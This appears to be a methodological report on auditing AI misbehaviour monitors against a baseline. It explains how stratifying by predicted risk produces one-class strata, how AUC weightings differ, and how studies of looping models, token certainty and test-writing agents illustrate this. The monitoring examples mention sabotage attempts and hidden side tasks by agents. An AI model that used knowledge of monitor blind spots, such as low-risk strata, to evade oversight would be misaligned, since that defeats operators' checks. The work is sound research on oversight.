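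De Negri and colleagues also compared the monitors on timing. The length rule fires only at the last token, when the loop has already used up the budget. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on about 5% of healthy responses, the probe's first alarm came before the loop began in 66% of the degenerate responses it flagged on Apertus, 59% on Llama and 26% on Mistral. With randomly placed alarms, the figures would have been 25%, 34% and 17%. However, loops on Apertus and Llama usually start after the point where a healthy response would have ended, and the researchers acknowledge that the probes may partly be tracking how long the response has run.

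### Chance

A small stratum can be one-class by luck. If it holds n independent cases, each positive with probability p, then all of them are positive with probability pⁿ and all are negative with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing only one class is the sum:

pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

In a stratum of 100 cases, each with a 2% risk, the chance that all are positive is negligible, and the chance that none are is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%. About one such stratum in eight would contain no positive cases, even though positivity holds.

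Dividing cases into finer strata quickly raises the probability that a stratum contains only one class. A single stratum of 1,000 cases, each with a 2% chance of being positive, is almost certain to contain a positive. If the auditor divides it into 20 strata of 50 cases, each stratum has a 36% chance of containing none, so about seven of the 20 will be one-class.

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, which often fails when a data set contains several responses to the same prompt. Suppose 100 cases consist of ten responses to each of ten prompts, and responses to the same prompt always share a label. The stratum then amounts to ten independent draws, and the chance that it has no positive rises from 13% to 82%. Real responses to one prompt usually fall between full independence and always sharing a label.

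A one-class stratum still limits how common the missing class can be. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the limit for small drug trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect. They look for the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance, by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

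This is close to 3/n unless n is small. For stratum A, with 1,000 negatives, the limit on the share of positives is 0.30%. For stratum F, with 150 positives, the limit on the share of negatives is 2.0%. Positives in A may therefore be rare but not negligible. If the operator later runs 100,000 transcripts at that level of risk, up to about 300 could be positive. The auditor would need about 3,000 cases with no positives to lower the limit to 0.1%.

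A clean sample is even weaker evidence about whether the missing class is impossible or only very rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a test with no harmful outputs should shift the odds between two candidate harm rates. For 520 prompts, the size of the benchmark AdvBench, a clean result favours a rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by a factor of about 14, but favours 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3. The same arithmetic applies to stratum A. Zero positives are certain if the risk is exactly zero and have a probability of 37% if it is 0.1% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), so the result favours impossibility by a factor of 2.7. Against a risk of 0.01%, the factor is only 1.1.

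### Labels fixed by construction

A stratum can contain only one class because the label's definition rules out the other. De Negri and colleagues defined a degenerate response as one that loops until it hits the token limit. A response that ends earlier is therefore healthy by definition, even if it looped for a while first, so sampling more short responses would add only negatives. A definition that also counted temporary loops as degenerate could put positives in the same stratum.

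Ring and Schomaker (2025), in *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Positivity Issues*, argue that true structural violations are extremely rare in medicine, because somebody will occasionally give patients a treatment even when it is illegal or known to be dangerous for them. Its probability is therefore tiny but not zero. Zivich and colleagues accept that such mistakes happen but still count the violation as structural when the probability is small enough. The dispute matters less for monitors, because a program that assigns labels by a fixed rule applies that rule to every case.

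The clearest structural violation of overlap occurs when the label is itself a threshold on the baseline's input. In medicine, for example, doctors start some treatments when a blood count falls below a set value. *A First Course in Causal Inference* points out that overlap then fails by definition, since the propensity score is 0 on one side of the threshold and 1 on the other. Researchers can work around this by comparing patients just above the threshold with patients just below it, who should be nearly alike. This comparison does not help an auditor, because positives just above a length threshold and negatives just below it still differ in length, and a monitor that measured length precisely would rank them all correctly. If the baseline's score determines the label, every monitor is also redundant in that stratum.

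A stratum that is one-class because of how the test data were constructed may not stay one-class in deployment. In the agent data that Hollinsworth and colleagues used, every step of a run without a hidden side task was negative. A baseline that read the agent's instructions could put all those steps in one stratum, which would then contain only negatives. But a deployed agent might misbehave without being given a hidden side task, and that stratum would then contain positives too.

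Labelling errors can also produce a one-class stratum. De Negri and colleagues first had a language model judge the responses that reached the limit, and it labelled all 450 of Mistral's as degenerate. Human reviewers then read every one and overturned six of the labels, which supplied all the negatives in Mistral's upper stratum. Across the three models they overturned 17, mostly for responses that looked repetitive but still contained useful work, such as checking cases one by one.

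### A baseline fitted on the audited cases

A text classifier that gives each word its own weight can have more weights than cases, and it can then usually fit any set of labels perfectly, even random ones. Suppose an auditor fits such a classifier, with no restriction on its weights, to 200 transcripts whose labels are unrelated to their wording, and then uses it to predict the risk of the same transcripts. The predictions will be close to 0 for the negatives and close to 1 for the positives, so every non-empty stratum will be one-class. A monitor will seem unable to add anything to this baseline, even though the classifier's AUC on new transcripts would be about 0.5.

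Less extreme versions are easy to miss. Zivich and colleagues fitted a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, twice to the same data, which included the group of 15 people who all received the treatment. When each final group in a tree had to contain at least ten people, the estimated probabilities were close to those of a simple regression. When the minimum was five, the forest could produce a probability of exactly zero.

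The underlying fault is that each prediction contains a trace of the label it is supposed to predict. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016) shows how a similar leak biases estimates of treatment effects. In its simulation, each prediction includes a small fraction of that case's own random error, and the estimates are well away from the true value. The bias disappears when the predictions are fitted on one half of the sample and the treatment effect is estimated on the other.

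Splitting the data in half would leave the auditor with only half the cases to sort. Out-of-fold prediction, also called cross-fitting, avoids that loss. *DR-Learners for Generalizing CATEs from a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes the procedure. The auditor divides the cases into several groups, called folds, fits the baseline on all but one of them, and uses it to predict the risk of the cases in the remaining fold. The auditor repeats this for each fold and pools the predictions, so that every case has a predicted risk from a baseline fitted without its label.

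Responses to the same prompt should go in the same fold. Otherwise, the baseline may predict a prompt's label by matching it to the same prompt in its training data. De Negri and colleagues split their data by prompt partly for this reason, so all ten responses to each prompt stay together.

The folds should also have the same proportion of positives. Leave-one-out prediction violates this rule as much as possible, because each fold is a single case and is therefore all positive or all negative. Suppose there are 50 positives and 50 negatives, and the baseline ignores its inputs and always predicts the share of positives in its training data. When the auditor leaves out a positive, 49 of the other 99 cases are positive, so the prediction is 0.495. When the auditor leaves out a negative, 50 of the other 99 are positive, so the prediction is 0.505. Every negative gets a higher predicted risk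 than every positive, so the baseline has an AUC of 0, and a boundary at 0.5 splits the cases into two one-class strata.

*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) measures milder forms of the same bias. With balanced classes and two cases per fold, one from each class, the average AUC was 0.50, as expected for an uninformative predictor. With five cases per fold and class proportions that five cases cannot reproduce, such as 10% or 30%, the AUCs were all below 0.45.

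A flexible curve that converts response length into risk can overfit, although raw length cannot because it needs no fitting. Out-of-fold prediction does not prevent one-class strata when the baseline is genuinely strong. For example, the length rule in the study of looping models has no fitted weights, yet one of its two strata is one-class.

### Empty strata

Empty strata usually arise when the boundaries are set at fixed values of predicted risk, such as 0.1, 0.2 and so on, because the baseline may not give any case a risk in some of the resulting ranges. The length rule, for example, has only two possible outputs, so it can fill at most two of the ten strata, however many responses the auditor collects.

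A strong baseline tends to leave the middle strata empty. In the normal model with an AUC of 0.99 and 5% positives, only 0.4% of cases have a risk between 0.4 and 0.5. An audit of 500 cases would have two cases in that range on average, and none about 14% of the time. With a weak baseline, the top strata are empty instead. At an AUC of 0.70 and the same share of positives, fewer than one case in 50,000 has a risk above 0.5, so the upper five strata will almost always be empty.

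An overfitted baseline also empties the middle strata of risk, because it pushes its predictions towards 0 and 1. An empty stratum does less harm than a one-class stratum, since it removes no cases from the audit. It matters only if cases at that level of risk will occur when the monitor is in use.

### Telling the causes apart

The auditor should check the baseline first, since an artefact there makes every later check meaningless. If the baseline was fitted on the audited cases, the auditor should predict the risks again out of fold and sort the cases into new strata. Any one-class stratum that becomes mixed was probably an artefact. A large drop in the baseline's AUC from the old predictions to the new ones also suggests an artefact.

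The next step is to check how the labels were assigned, because, as Zivich and colleagues stress, the data alone cannot separate a structural violation from a chance one. A practical test is to try to describe a case in the stratum that would get the missing label. Under De Negri and colleagues' definition, no response that stopped after 200 tokens can be degenerate, so the test fails there. But an auditor could probably describe a short transcript in stratum A that contains a sabotage attempt.

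With thousands of inputs, it may not be obvious what the cases in a stratum have in common. Ring and Schomaker mention a method that grows a decision tree to find groups in which one treatment is missing or rare. An auditor can use the same method to find groups in which one label is missing or rare. If a group with only one label has a short description, such as "ended before the token limit", the auditor knows which rule to look up. The auditor has to choose a threshold for "rare", and if the tree makes its groups small enough, some will have only one label by chance.

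If no known rule excludes the missing class, the auditor can check whether its absence is surprising. Suppose the out-of-fold predictions for the 1,000 cases in stratum A average 0.5%. The expected number of positives is five, and the chance of finding none is about 0.7%. Either the baseline predicts too high a risk at that end of the scale, or the auditor has overlooked a labelling rule or a run of labelling errors. Rereading a sample of the cases should help the auditor decide which.

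If the baseline's predictions average 0.1% in a stratum of 1,000 cases, the expected number of positives is one and the chance of seeing none is 37%, so their absence is unsurprising. A strong baseline has made positives rare in the stratum, and chance has left them out of this sample. More data should eventually make the stratum mixed, but the auditor will need roughly 1,000 further cases for each positive.

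## Which cases the averaged within-stratum AUC describes

An average of within-stratum AUCs leaves out strata A and F, whatever the reason they contain only one class. It describes only the 850 transcripts in B to E, although the auditor set out to test 2,000. The conclusions it can support depend on how much of the data it covers and how much weight each remaining stratum gets.

### Five measures of coverage

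Coverage is the share of the data that lies in the strata an estimate uses. The result depends heavily on what the auditor counts.

| Unit | In mixed strata | In total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strata | 4 | 6 | 67% |
| Cases | 850 | 2,000 | 42.5% |
| Positives | 280 | 430 | 65% |
| Negatives | 570 | 1,570 | 36% |
| Cross-class pairs | 21,200 | 675,100 | 3.1% |

The share of strata is the least useful of these, because it depends on where the auditor draws the boundaries. If the auditor split stratum A into ten, only 4 of 15 strata would be mixed and coverage would fall to 27%, although the estimate would use the same transcripts.

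Claims about catching misbehaviour depend on the share of positives that the average covers, and claims about false alarms depend on the share of negatives. The average leaves out the 150 positives in stratum F, 35% of the total, because F has no negatives to compare them with. Coverage of negatives is much lower because 1,000 of the 1,570 negatives are in stratum A, which the average also leaves out.

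An auditor who wants to say how much of an operator's traffic the estimate covers needs the coverage of cases, which is an average of the other two:

coverage of cases = π × coverage of positives + (1 − π) × coverage of negatives

Here π is the share of positive cases, 21.5% in the test set. If only 1% of the operator's traffic were positive, and each class were spread over the strata as before, coverage of cases would be 36.6%. Quoting 42.5% for real traffic therefore assumes that positives are as common there as in the test set.

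The 3.1% figure for pairs is the λ of the earlier identity. Most cross-class pairs span two strata even when every stratum is mixed, so this figure does not mean that one-class strata have removed 97% of the evidence. If both classes were spread evenly over six strata, one pair in six would lie inside a stratum, and with 100 strata, one in 100 would.

The number of within-stratum pairs is the wrong total for an auditor to divide by when measuring coverage, because one-class strata contain no cross-class pairs and so add nothing to it. All 21,200 within-stratum pairs here are in B to E, so coverage is 100%, and it would still be 100% if 90 of 100 strata were one-class.

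### How to weight the strata

An average over strata has the general form

average AUC = Σ (wₛ × AUCₛ) / Σ wₛ

where wₛ is the weight of stratum s. Suppose the monitor's AUC is 0.70 in B, 0.65 in C, 0.62 in D and 0.80 in E. The table applies five weightings to these values. The Mantel–Haenszel weights take their name from a standard method for combining results across strata, and n is the number of cases in the stratum, n₁ + n₀. The last column gives the standard deviation that the average would have if the monitor were uninformative, using the variance formula for a single stratum from earlier.

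| Weighting | wₛ | B | C | D | E | Average AUC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.693 | 0.041 |
| Positives | n₁ | 7% | 21% | 38% | 34% | 0.693 | 0.050 |
| Cases | n | 47% | 24% | 18% | 12% | 0.686 | 0.038 |
| Pairs | n₁ × n₀ | 36% | 40% | 22% | 2% | 0.665 | 0.032 |
| Mantel–Haenszel | n₁ × n₀ / n | 20% | 43% | 32% | 5% | 0.657 | 0.029 |

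The averages differ by less than 0.04, but that is enough to change which of two monitors looks better. A second monitor with an AUC of 0.68 in all four strata would rank below this one under the first three weightings and above it under the last two.

Weighting the stratum AUCs by positives gives the chance that a random positive from the mixed strata outscores a random negative from the same stratum. Weighting by cases describes the stratum that a typical transcript falls in. Weighting by positive-negative pairs gives the within-stratum AUC used in the earlier identity for the pooled AUC. Equal weights describe a typical stratum, which is rarely of interest in itself.

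Some weightings also depend on where the stratum boundaries fall. Suppose the auditor splits B into two strata, each with 10 positives and 190 negatives. Under equal weights, those 400 transcripts now count for 40% of the average instead of 25%. Under pair weights, they count for less, because the number of within-stratum pairs among them drops from 7,600 to 3,800. Their combined Mantel–Haenszel weight stays at 19, and their weights by positives and by cases don't change either.

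Mantel–Haenszel weights give the least noisy average. The variance of an average of independent estimates is smallest when each estimate is weighted by the inverse of its variance. For an uninformative monitor, the variance in one stratum is (n + 1) / (12 × n₁ × n₀), and its inverse is almost exactly proportional to the Mantel–Haenszel weight, n₁ × n₀ / n. Weighting by positives gives the noisiest average because it puts a third of the weight on E, which has only five negatives. If E's AUC were 0.60 instead of 0.80, a change of 1.5 standard deviations, the average weighted by positives would fall from 0.693 to 0.625, while the average weighted by pairs would fall by less than 0.005.

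If the monitor had the same true AUC at every level of risk, all the weightings would estimate the same number and the auditor could choose the least noisy one. The four AUCs in the example are noisy enough to be compatible with a single true value of about 0.66, but they provide no evidence about whether that value also holds in A and F.

Weighting strata equally or by cases forces the auditor to notice A and F, because both schemes give them positive weight and the average then needs an AUC for each. Pair weights and Mantel–Haenszel weights are both zero in a one-class stratum. With pair weights, a program can add up the correctly ordered pairs in all six strata, divide by the total number of within-stratum pairs, and return 0.665 without dividing by zero. The output doesn't show that 1,150 transcripts had no effect on the result. The Mantel–Haenszel average also runs without error unless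 a stratum is empty, in which case n is zero and the weight is 0/0.

### The covariate-adjusted ROC curve

Medical statisticians have developed the weighting by positives furthest. The AUC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of positives a test detects against its false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. Janes and Pepe (2006), in *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve*, proposed a version of the curve that lets the threshold differ between groups of patients. A covariate is a background characteristic such as age. In an audit, the covariate is baseline-predicted risk.

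To find the point on the curve for a false-alarm rate of 5%, the auditor sets each stratum's threshold at the score that 5% of its negatives exceed. The curve's height there is the share of all positives that exceed their own stratum's threshold. Repeating this for every false-alarm rate gives the whole curve.

The area under it is

adjusted AUC = ∫ AUC(x) dH(x)

where AUC(x) is the AUC among cases with covariate value x and H is the distribution of the covariate among positives, as Inácio de Carvalho and Rodríguez-Álvarez (2018), in *Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve*, write it. To estimate the area from strata, Janes, Longton and Pepe (2009), in *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis*, give each positive the share of negatives in its own stratum that it outscores, and then average over the positives. In the running example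 this produces the 0.693 in the second row of the table, for the positives in B to E.

Leaving out a one-class stratum changes what the curve describes only if the stratum contains positives. Stratum A contains none, so it has no weight in H. Stratum F has 35% of the weight but no negatives, so the auditor cannot set a threshold there. Fanjul-Hevia, Pardo-Fernández and González-Manteiga (2024), in *A new test for assessing the covariate effect in ROC curves*, accordingly define the curve for a single covariate value only where that value can occur in both the healthy and the diseased. For an auditor using this curve, the relevant coverage is the 65% of positives, not the 42.5% of cases.

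A similar one-sided condition applies to estimates of how a treatment affected the people who received it. There must be comparable untreated people for everyone who was treated, but there need not be comparable treated people for everyone who was untreated, as Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *Average treatment effect on the treated, under lack of positivity*.

Janes and Pepe's own example had complete coverage of positives by design, because the original study had matched each man who later developed prostate cancer with three men who did not and who were within a year of his age. Janes and Pepe used these 429 men with cancer and 1,287 without it to evaluate prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a substance in the blood that tends to rise with age. With thresholds set so that 5% of the men without cancer at each age would test positive, PSA detected 27% of the cancers (95% interval,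 23% to 32%).

Modelling the negatives' scores can hide the fact that a stratum has no negatives. The Stata software by Janes and colleagues stratifies by default, but it can instead fit a straight line relating the negatives' scores to the covariate. An auditor who chose this option with predicted risk as the covariate would get a threshold for F from a line fitted to the negatives in A to E. All 430 positives would then count towards the result, but the contribution of the 150 in F would depend entirely on the line also holding in F, which can't be checked without negatives there.

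Janes and Pepe also mention reversing their curve when the priority is to limit missed cases. The reversed curve fixes the share of positives missed at every level and averages the false-alarm rates over the negatives. Its area therefore weights each stratum by its negatives, which gives 0.682 in the running example. Coverage is 36%, and the stratum that matters is now A, because F has no negatives and gets no weight.

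Neither curve measures how much the monitor improves on the baseline overall, which Janes and Pepe call the incremental value. They stress that it can be low even when the adjusted accuracy is high. For example, perfect ordering within B to E gives an adjusted AUC of 1 but raises the baseline's pooled AUC by only the 0.016 calculated earlier.

### A regression has the same limit

An auditor might hope to avoid the problem by fitting one regression to all 2,000 transcripts. A common choice is logistic regression, which here would predict the label from the stratum and the monitor's score m:

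ln(r / (1 − r)) = aₛ + b × m

Here r is the probability that a case is positive and aₛ is a separate constant for each stratum. If the monitor is redundant, b is zero. The software reports a single estimate of b and a sample size of 2,000, with no missing values.

But the cases contribute very unequally to that estimate. Its precision depends on the Fisher information, which in large samples is the inverse of the estimate's variance. Let η be the right-hand side of the equation and let y be 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative. One case then adds yη − ln(1 + e^η) to the log-likelihood, the quantity that the regression maximizes. The more sharply this curves as η changes, the more precisely the case helps to pin down b. The first derivative is y − r, and the second is −r(1 − r). Once the regression has also estimated the constants aₛ, the information about b is

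Σ r(1 − r) × (m − m̄)²

where m̄ is the average score in the case's stratum, weighted by r(1 − r). The factor r(1 − r) is also the variance of the label. If the baseline already predicts a label almost perfectly, observing it reveals little about the monitor.

Suppose the monitor adds little, so that r is roughly constant within a stratum, and that its scores vary equally in all strata. The information from each stratum is then proportional to n × r(1 − r).

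| Stratum | Cases | r(1 − r) | n × r(1 − r) | Share of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 400 | 0.0475 | 19 | 20% |
| C | 200 | 0.21 | 42 | 43% |
| D | 150 | 0.21 | 31.5 | 32% |
| E | 100 | 0.0475 | 4.75 | 5% |
| F | 150 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Strata C and D hold 17.5% of the transcripts and supply about 76% of the information. The total information from all 2,000 transcripts is 97.25. A transcript with a risk of one half supplies 0.25, so 389 of them would supply the same total.

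Replacing the strata with the baseline's exact score hardly changes this. The regression might then give the transcripts in A an average risk of 0.1% instead of zero. Together they would supply about 1 unit of information, around 1% of the total. The estimate of b would still apply to A, but only because the equation assumes b is the same at every level of risk.

The fourth column of the table, n × r(1 − r), equals the Mantel–Haenszel weight, n₁ × n₀ / n, because r is n₁/n. A regression on all the cases and a Mantel–Haenszel average over the mixed strata therefore give the most weight to the same transcripts.

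### Trimming and overlap weights

Researchers who study treatment effects face the same choice when some patients are almost certain to receive a treatment and others almost certain not to. They can trim the sample, discarding patients whose propensity score is close to 0 or 1. In *Moving the Goalposts*, Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2006) looked for the subsample that gives the most precise estimate of the average effect. They found that dropping everyone with a score outside 0.1 to 0.9 approximates that subsample well for a wide range of distributions.

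In the running example, this rule would drop B and E as well as A and F. That would leave 350 transcripts, a loss of 82.5% of the data, and lower the Mantel–Haenszel average from 0.657 to 0.637. Losses this large are not unusual for the method. Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2014), in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, mention an example from Crump and colleagues' own work in which the cutoff of 0.1 removed 90% of the sample. They also object that results can be sensitive to the cutoff and that theory offers little guidance on choosing it.

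Their alternative, overlap weights, has no cutoff. Each person's weight is the probability of belonging to the opposite group. In an audit, a positive gets weight 1 − r and a negative gets weight r. In stratum B, each of the 20 positives has weight 0.95 and each of the 380 negatives has weight 0.05, so each class has a total weight of 19. In stratum A, every negative has weight zero. Each class's total weight in a stratum is again n₁ × n₀ / n, so an AUC averaged with Mantel–Haenszel weights describes the overlap population.

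Li and colleagues place overlap weights in a family that also includes weights for the whole sample, the treated and the untreated, which in an audit correspond to weighting by cases, positives and negatives, respectively. They prove that overlap weights give the smallest large-sample variance in this family if the outcome's variance is the same in both groups and at every covariate value.

Statisticians disagree about whether the overlap population is worth studying for its own sake. Li and colleagues call it "a population of substantial clinical or policy interest", since it consists mainly of patients among whom both treatments are currently common. They also question the usual target, an average over everyone, because many samples do not represent a natural population and because the average describes what would happen if all patients switched treatment, which doctors would rarely consider.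 An auditor could similarly argue that a second source of information is most useful in the middle strata, where the baseline leaves real doubt about a transcript.

According to Li and colleagues, Crump and colleagues were less enthusiastic about their own proposal and saw the overlap population only as a way to deal with the difficulty of learning about the population of primary interest. Nethery, Mealli and Dominici (2018) warn that after trimming or down-weighting, the estimates may not represent the people policymakers care about. In *Doubly Robust Estimators with Weak Overlap*, Ma, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2026) object that a new target redefines the question, so that researchers settle for a population they can study in place of the one they want to study.

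Ma and colleagues also show that a trimmed estimate can mislead researchers who still interpret it as an answer to the original question. They simulated 10,000 data sets with a true effect of zero and gave the estimator a wrong model of the outcome but a correct model of the propensity score, which should have been enough to protect it. Without trimming, 93.8% of its 95% confidence intervals contained zero. When they trimmed cases within 0.10 of the boundary, only 33.8% did. *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025) describes the bias from trimming as often difficult to quantify.

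*Partially Retargeted Balancing Weights for Causal Effect Estimation Under Positivity Violations* (2025) develops weights that target a population between the original and overlap populations, so researchers can give up only part of the original target. In *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) advise researchers to choose one primary target and report others as supplementary analyses.

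For a monitor, the choice should depend on what the operator will do in the strata left out. An operator might use the baseline alone to pass every transcript in A and send every transcript in F to a reviewer. The monitor's score would then matter only in B to E, so the mixed strata would be the right population to study. But if the monitor screens all traffic, leaving out A is a serious omission, because an operator might buy a monitor specifically to catch misbehaviour in transcripts with a low baseline risk.

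The overlap population also depends on the baseline, because a stronger baseline leaves fewer cases in the middle of the risk scale. If one auditor stratifies by response length and another by a strong text classifier, their averages cover different transcripts, even when the monitor and test set are the same. A lower AUC in the second audit could mean that the text classifier accounts for more of the monitor's performance, or that the transcripts still in the average are harder.

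### Token-level certainty

A study of language models' certainty shows how much these choices can matter in real data. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and researchers use more concentrated probabilities as a sign that an answer is correct. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked whether this concentration distinguishes correct from incorrect answers to the same question, or only easy questions from hard ones.

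They tested five models on the benchmarks AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, which each contain 30 mathematics competition questions, and GPQA-Diamond, which contains 198 multiple-choice science questions. Each model answered each of the 258 questions 512 times, for a total of 660,480 responses, of which 641,173 met the criteria for the main analysis. The researchers compared four measures of certainty. They relied most on the logit gap, which is the difference in log probability between the most probable next token and the twentieth most probable, averaged over the response.

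Each combination of a model and a question works like a stratum, since all its responses answer the same question. Correct responses count as positives because certainty should be higher for correct answers. Of the 1,290 combinations, 865 had both correct and incorrect responses. The other 425, a third of the total, had only correct or only incorrect responses, so no within-question AUC could be calculated for them. Chance is unlikely to explain many of these. If a model gave a wrong answer 1% of the time, 512 independent responses would all be correct in only 0.6% of cases.

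On average over the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, 99.05% of pairs of one correct and one incorrect response were pairs of responses to different questions. The pooled AUC for logit gap was 0.799, nearly the same as the 0.801 for these pairs alone. Within questions, the AUC was 0.615 when each mixed question had equal weight and 0.583 when each pair had equal weight.

The two within-question figures differ because weighting by pairs gives more weight to questions that a model gets right about half the time. A question with 512 responses has 65,536 pairs if half the responses are correct, but 511 if only one is incorrect. Equal weighting counts both questions the same, even though the second question's AUC depends on one incorrect response. The table gives the logit-gap results for each model, averaged over the three benchmarks.

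| Model | Within-question AUC, equal question weights | Within-question AUC, equal pair weights | Cross-question index, all questions | Cross-question index, mixed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.674 | 0.633 | 0.764 | 0.730 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.647 | 0.642 | 0.758 | 0.734 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 0.656 | 0.619 | 0.776 | 0.745 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 0.568 | 0.498 | 0.732 | 0.498 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.529 | 0.526 | 0.668 | 0.621 |
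| Average | 0.615 | 0.583 | 0.740 | 0.666 |

For Gemma 4-26B, certainty seems to indicate which answer is correct somewhat better than chance when questions are weighted equally, but no better than chance when pairs are weighted equally.

The cross-question index in the last two columns measures how well certainty ranks questions by difficulty. It is the probability that, of two questions a model answers with different accuracy, the one with higher accuracy also has higher average certainty, with ties counted as half. Over all questions the index was 0.740, compared with 0.615 within questions (95% interval for the difference, 0.083 to 0.168).

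However, the two numbers describe different sets of questions. Zhou and colleagues calculated the index from all 1,290 combinations, but could calculate the AUC only from the 865 mixed ones. When they recalculated the index on the mixed questions, it fell to 0.666. This removed the questions a model always or never got right, which differ most in accuracy and should be among the easiest to tell apart. The difference from the within-question AUC shrank from 0.125 to 0.051, and its interval (−0.007 to 0.112) now included zero. The result was similar for self-certainty, another of the four measures. For the other two, the difference also shrank, but its interval stayed above zero. The researchers conclude that the selection of questions partly explains why certainty seemed so much better at ranking questions than at ranking answers.

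Leaving out one-class questions does no harm if the aim is to choose among several answers to the same question, because the choice can't affect accuracy when the answers are all correct or all wrong. But very easy and very hard questions matter when deciding how many answers to generate. Zhou and colleagues used certainty for both purposes. They set the number of responses from certainty over the first 1,000 tokens and weighted the votes for each answer by certainty over the last 500. Their method reached 79.54% accuracy, compared with 78.71% for a simple majority vote over 256 responses, and generated 17.6% as many tokens as that vote.

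A monitor audit can easily repeat this recalculation. The baseline's AUC of 0.973 comes from all 2,000 transcripts, while the monitor's within-stratum average comes from 850. Those 850 form 159,600 cross-class pairs. The baseline orders 131,075 of them correctly and ties 21,200, so its AUC on the 850 transcripts is 0.888. Much of its apparent strength came from pairs with at least one transcript in A or F, all of which it ordered correctly.

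## What the mixed strata can and cannot say about the rest

Extending the average for strata B to E to A and F assumes that the monitor behaves the same way at levels of risk where the auditor could not test it. The auditor needs this assumption to conclude that a monitor is redundant everywhere because it ranks cases no better than chance in B to E, or that it is likely to help everywhere because it ranks them well there. A mistake would probably do the most harm in stratum A.

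### Positives the baseline misses

The baseline misses positives that it gives a very low predicted risk. An operator who reviews transcripts in order of baseline risk will reach them last, and one who lets everything in A pass will never see them. Catching these cases may be the main reason to run a monitor. In F the baseline already flags the positives, so a monitor can at most clear the occasional negative.

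Stratum A's 1,000 negatives are compatible with positives making up as much as about 0.3% of the stratum. If 500,000 deployed transcripts resemble those in A, they could therefore include 1,500 positives. Suppose the monitor's false-alarm rate in A is 1.2%, as in the earlier example. It will then raise about 6,000 false alarms on these transcripts. If it also catches 60% of the positives, it will find 900 of them, and about one alarm in eight will be real. If its scores in A are unrelated to the label, it will flag positives at the same 1.2% rate as negatives and find about 18.

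The audit measured the false-alarm rate, but its data cannot show whether the monitor would find 900 positives or 18. The true rate of positives could also be zero, in which case the 6,000 false alarms would achieve nothing.

Doctors face a similar trade-off when they add a test to a risk score. Standard scores predict heart attacks and strokes from measurements such as blood pressure and cholesterol, and doctors can add a scan of the calcium in the heart's arteries. Bell, White and colleagues reviewed six studies of the scan, with 17,961 participants, in *Evaluation of the Incremental Value of a Coronary Artery Calcium Score* (2022). Among people whom the score rated as low risk but the scan moved into a higher risk class, between 3.6% (13 of 362) and 14.5% (11 of 76) had a cardiovascular event in the following years, depending on the study. So for each person with an event whom the score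 had missed, the scan also moved up 6 to 27 people who had no event. The reviewers found no evidence that adding the scan benefits patients.

### A gain confined to the undetermined cases

A study of AI agents that write software tests shows how a monitor can be useful only in a mixed stratum. In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three language models 158 tasks from seven Python projects. In each task, the agent received code with an unfixed bug and had to write a test that would expose it. Unlike in misbehaviour monitoring, a positive label here means a good test, and a high score should indicate good work.

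To count as positive, a test had to fail on the buggy code and pass once the researchers applied the real fix. It also had to give the same result on a repeat run and keep failing after an unrelated change to the code. Of 1,255 attempts, 208 met these conditions.

The baseline used only how the test behaved on the buggy code and how many tokens, turns and seconds the attempt took, all of which an operator would know anyway. The monitor, a language model with 32 billion parameters, read the record of the agent's work and rated it on five criteria, without access to the real fix or the official test result.

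In 533 attempts, the agent submitted nothing, its test did not run, or the test ran without failing. A test that does not fail on the buggy code cannot go from failing to passing when someone fixes the bug, so all 533 attempts are negative by construction. In the other 722, the test failed on the buggy code, but only 28.8% of them were positive. Most of the rest failed for reasons unrelated to the bug.

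| Attempts | Number | AUC, baseline | AUC, baseline and judge | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,255 | 0.826 | 0.876 | 0.050 (0.020 to 0.081) |
| Test failed on the buggy code | 722 | 0.644 | 0.746 | 0.103 (0.044 to 0.169) |

The overall gain is about half the gain within the 722 undetermined attempts because only 49.1% of the 217,776 cross-class pairs (208 positives × 1,047 negatives) lie within that group. Each remaining pair matches a positive with one of the 533 attempts that could not succeed, and the baseline can order such a pair from the test's result alone. If it orders all of them correctly, the overall AUC should be 0.509 + 0.491 × 0.644 = 0.825 without the judge and 0.509 + 0.491 × 0.746 = 0.875 with it. Both are within 0.001 of the reported values, so the judge's gain seems to come entirely from the 722 attempts. An auditor who applied the 0.103 gain to all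 1,255 attempts would overstate the overall gain by about a factor of two.

The judge recovered some positives that the baseline missed. If an operator discards the half of the attempts that look least promising, the baseline alone keeps 93.3% of the good tests and loses about 14, while the baseline with the judge keeps 97.1% and loses about 6. All the lost tests come from the 722, because there are no good tests anywhere else.

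Yan and colleagues also made a small comparison that holds the baseline's main input fixed. They found 46 pairs of attempts at the same task, by the same agent and with the same result on the buggy code, in which one test was positive and the other negative. The judge scored the positive higher in 26 pairs, lower in 9, and the same in 11. Counting ties as half gives an AUC of 0.685.

The gain also varied between agents.

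| Agent | Attempts | AUC, baseline | Gain from the judge (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 315 | 0.652 | 0.110 (0.039 to 0.183) |
| Qwen3-8B | 624 | 0.862 | 0.020 (−0.009 to 0.050) |
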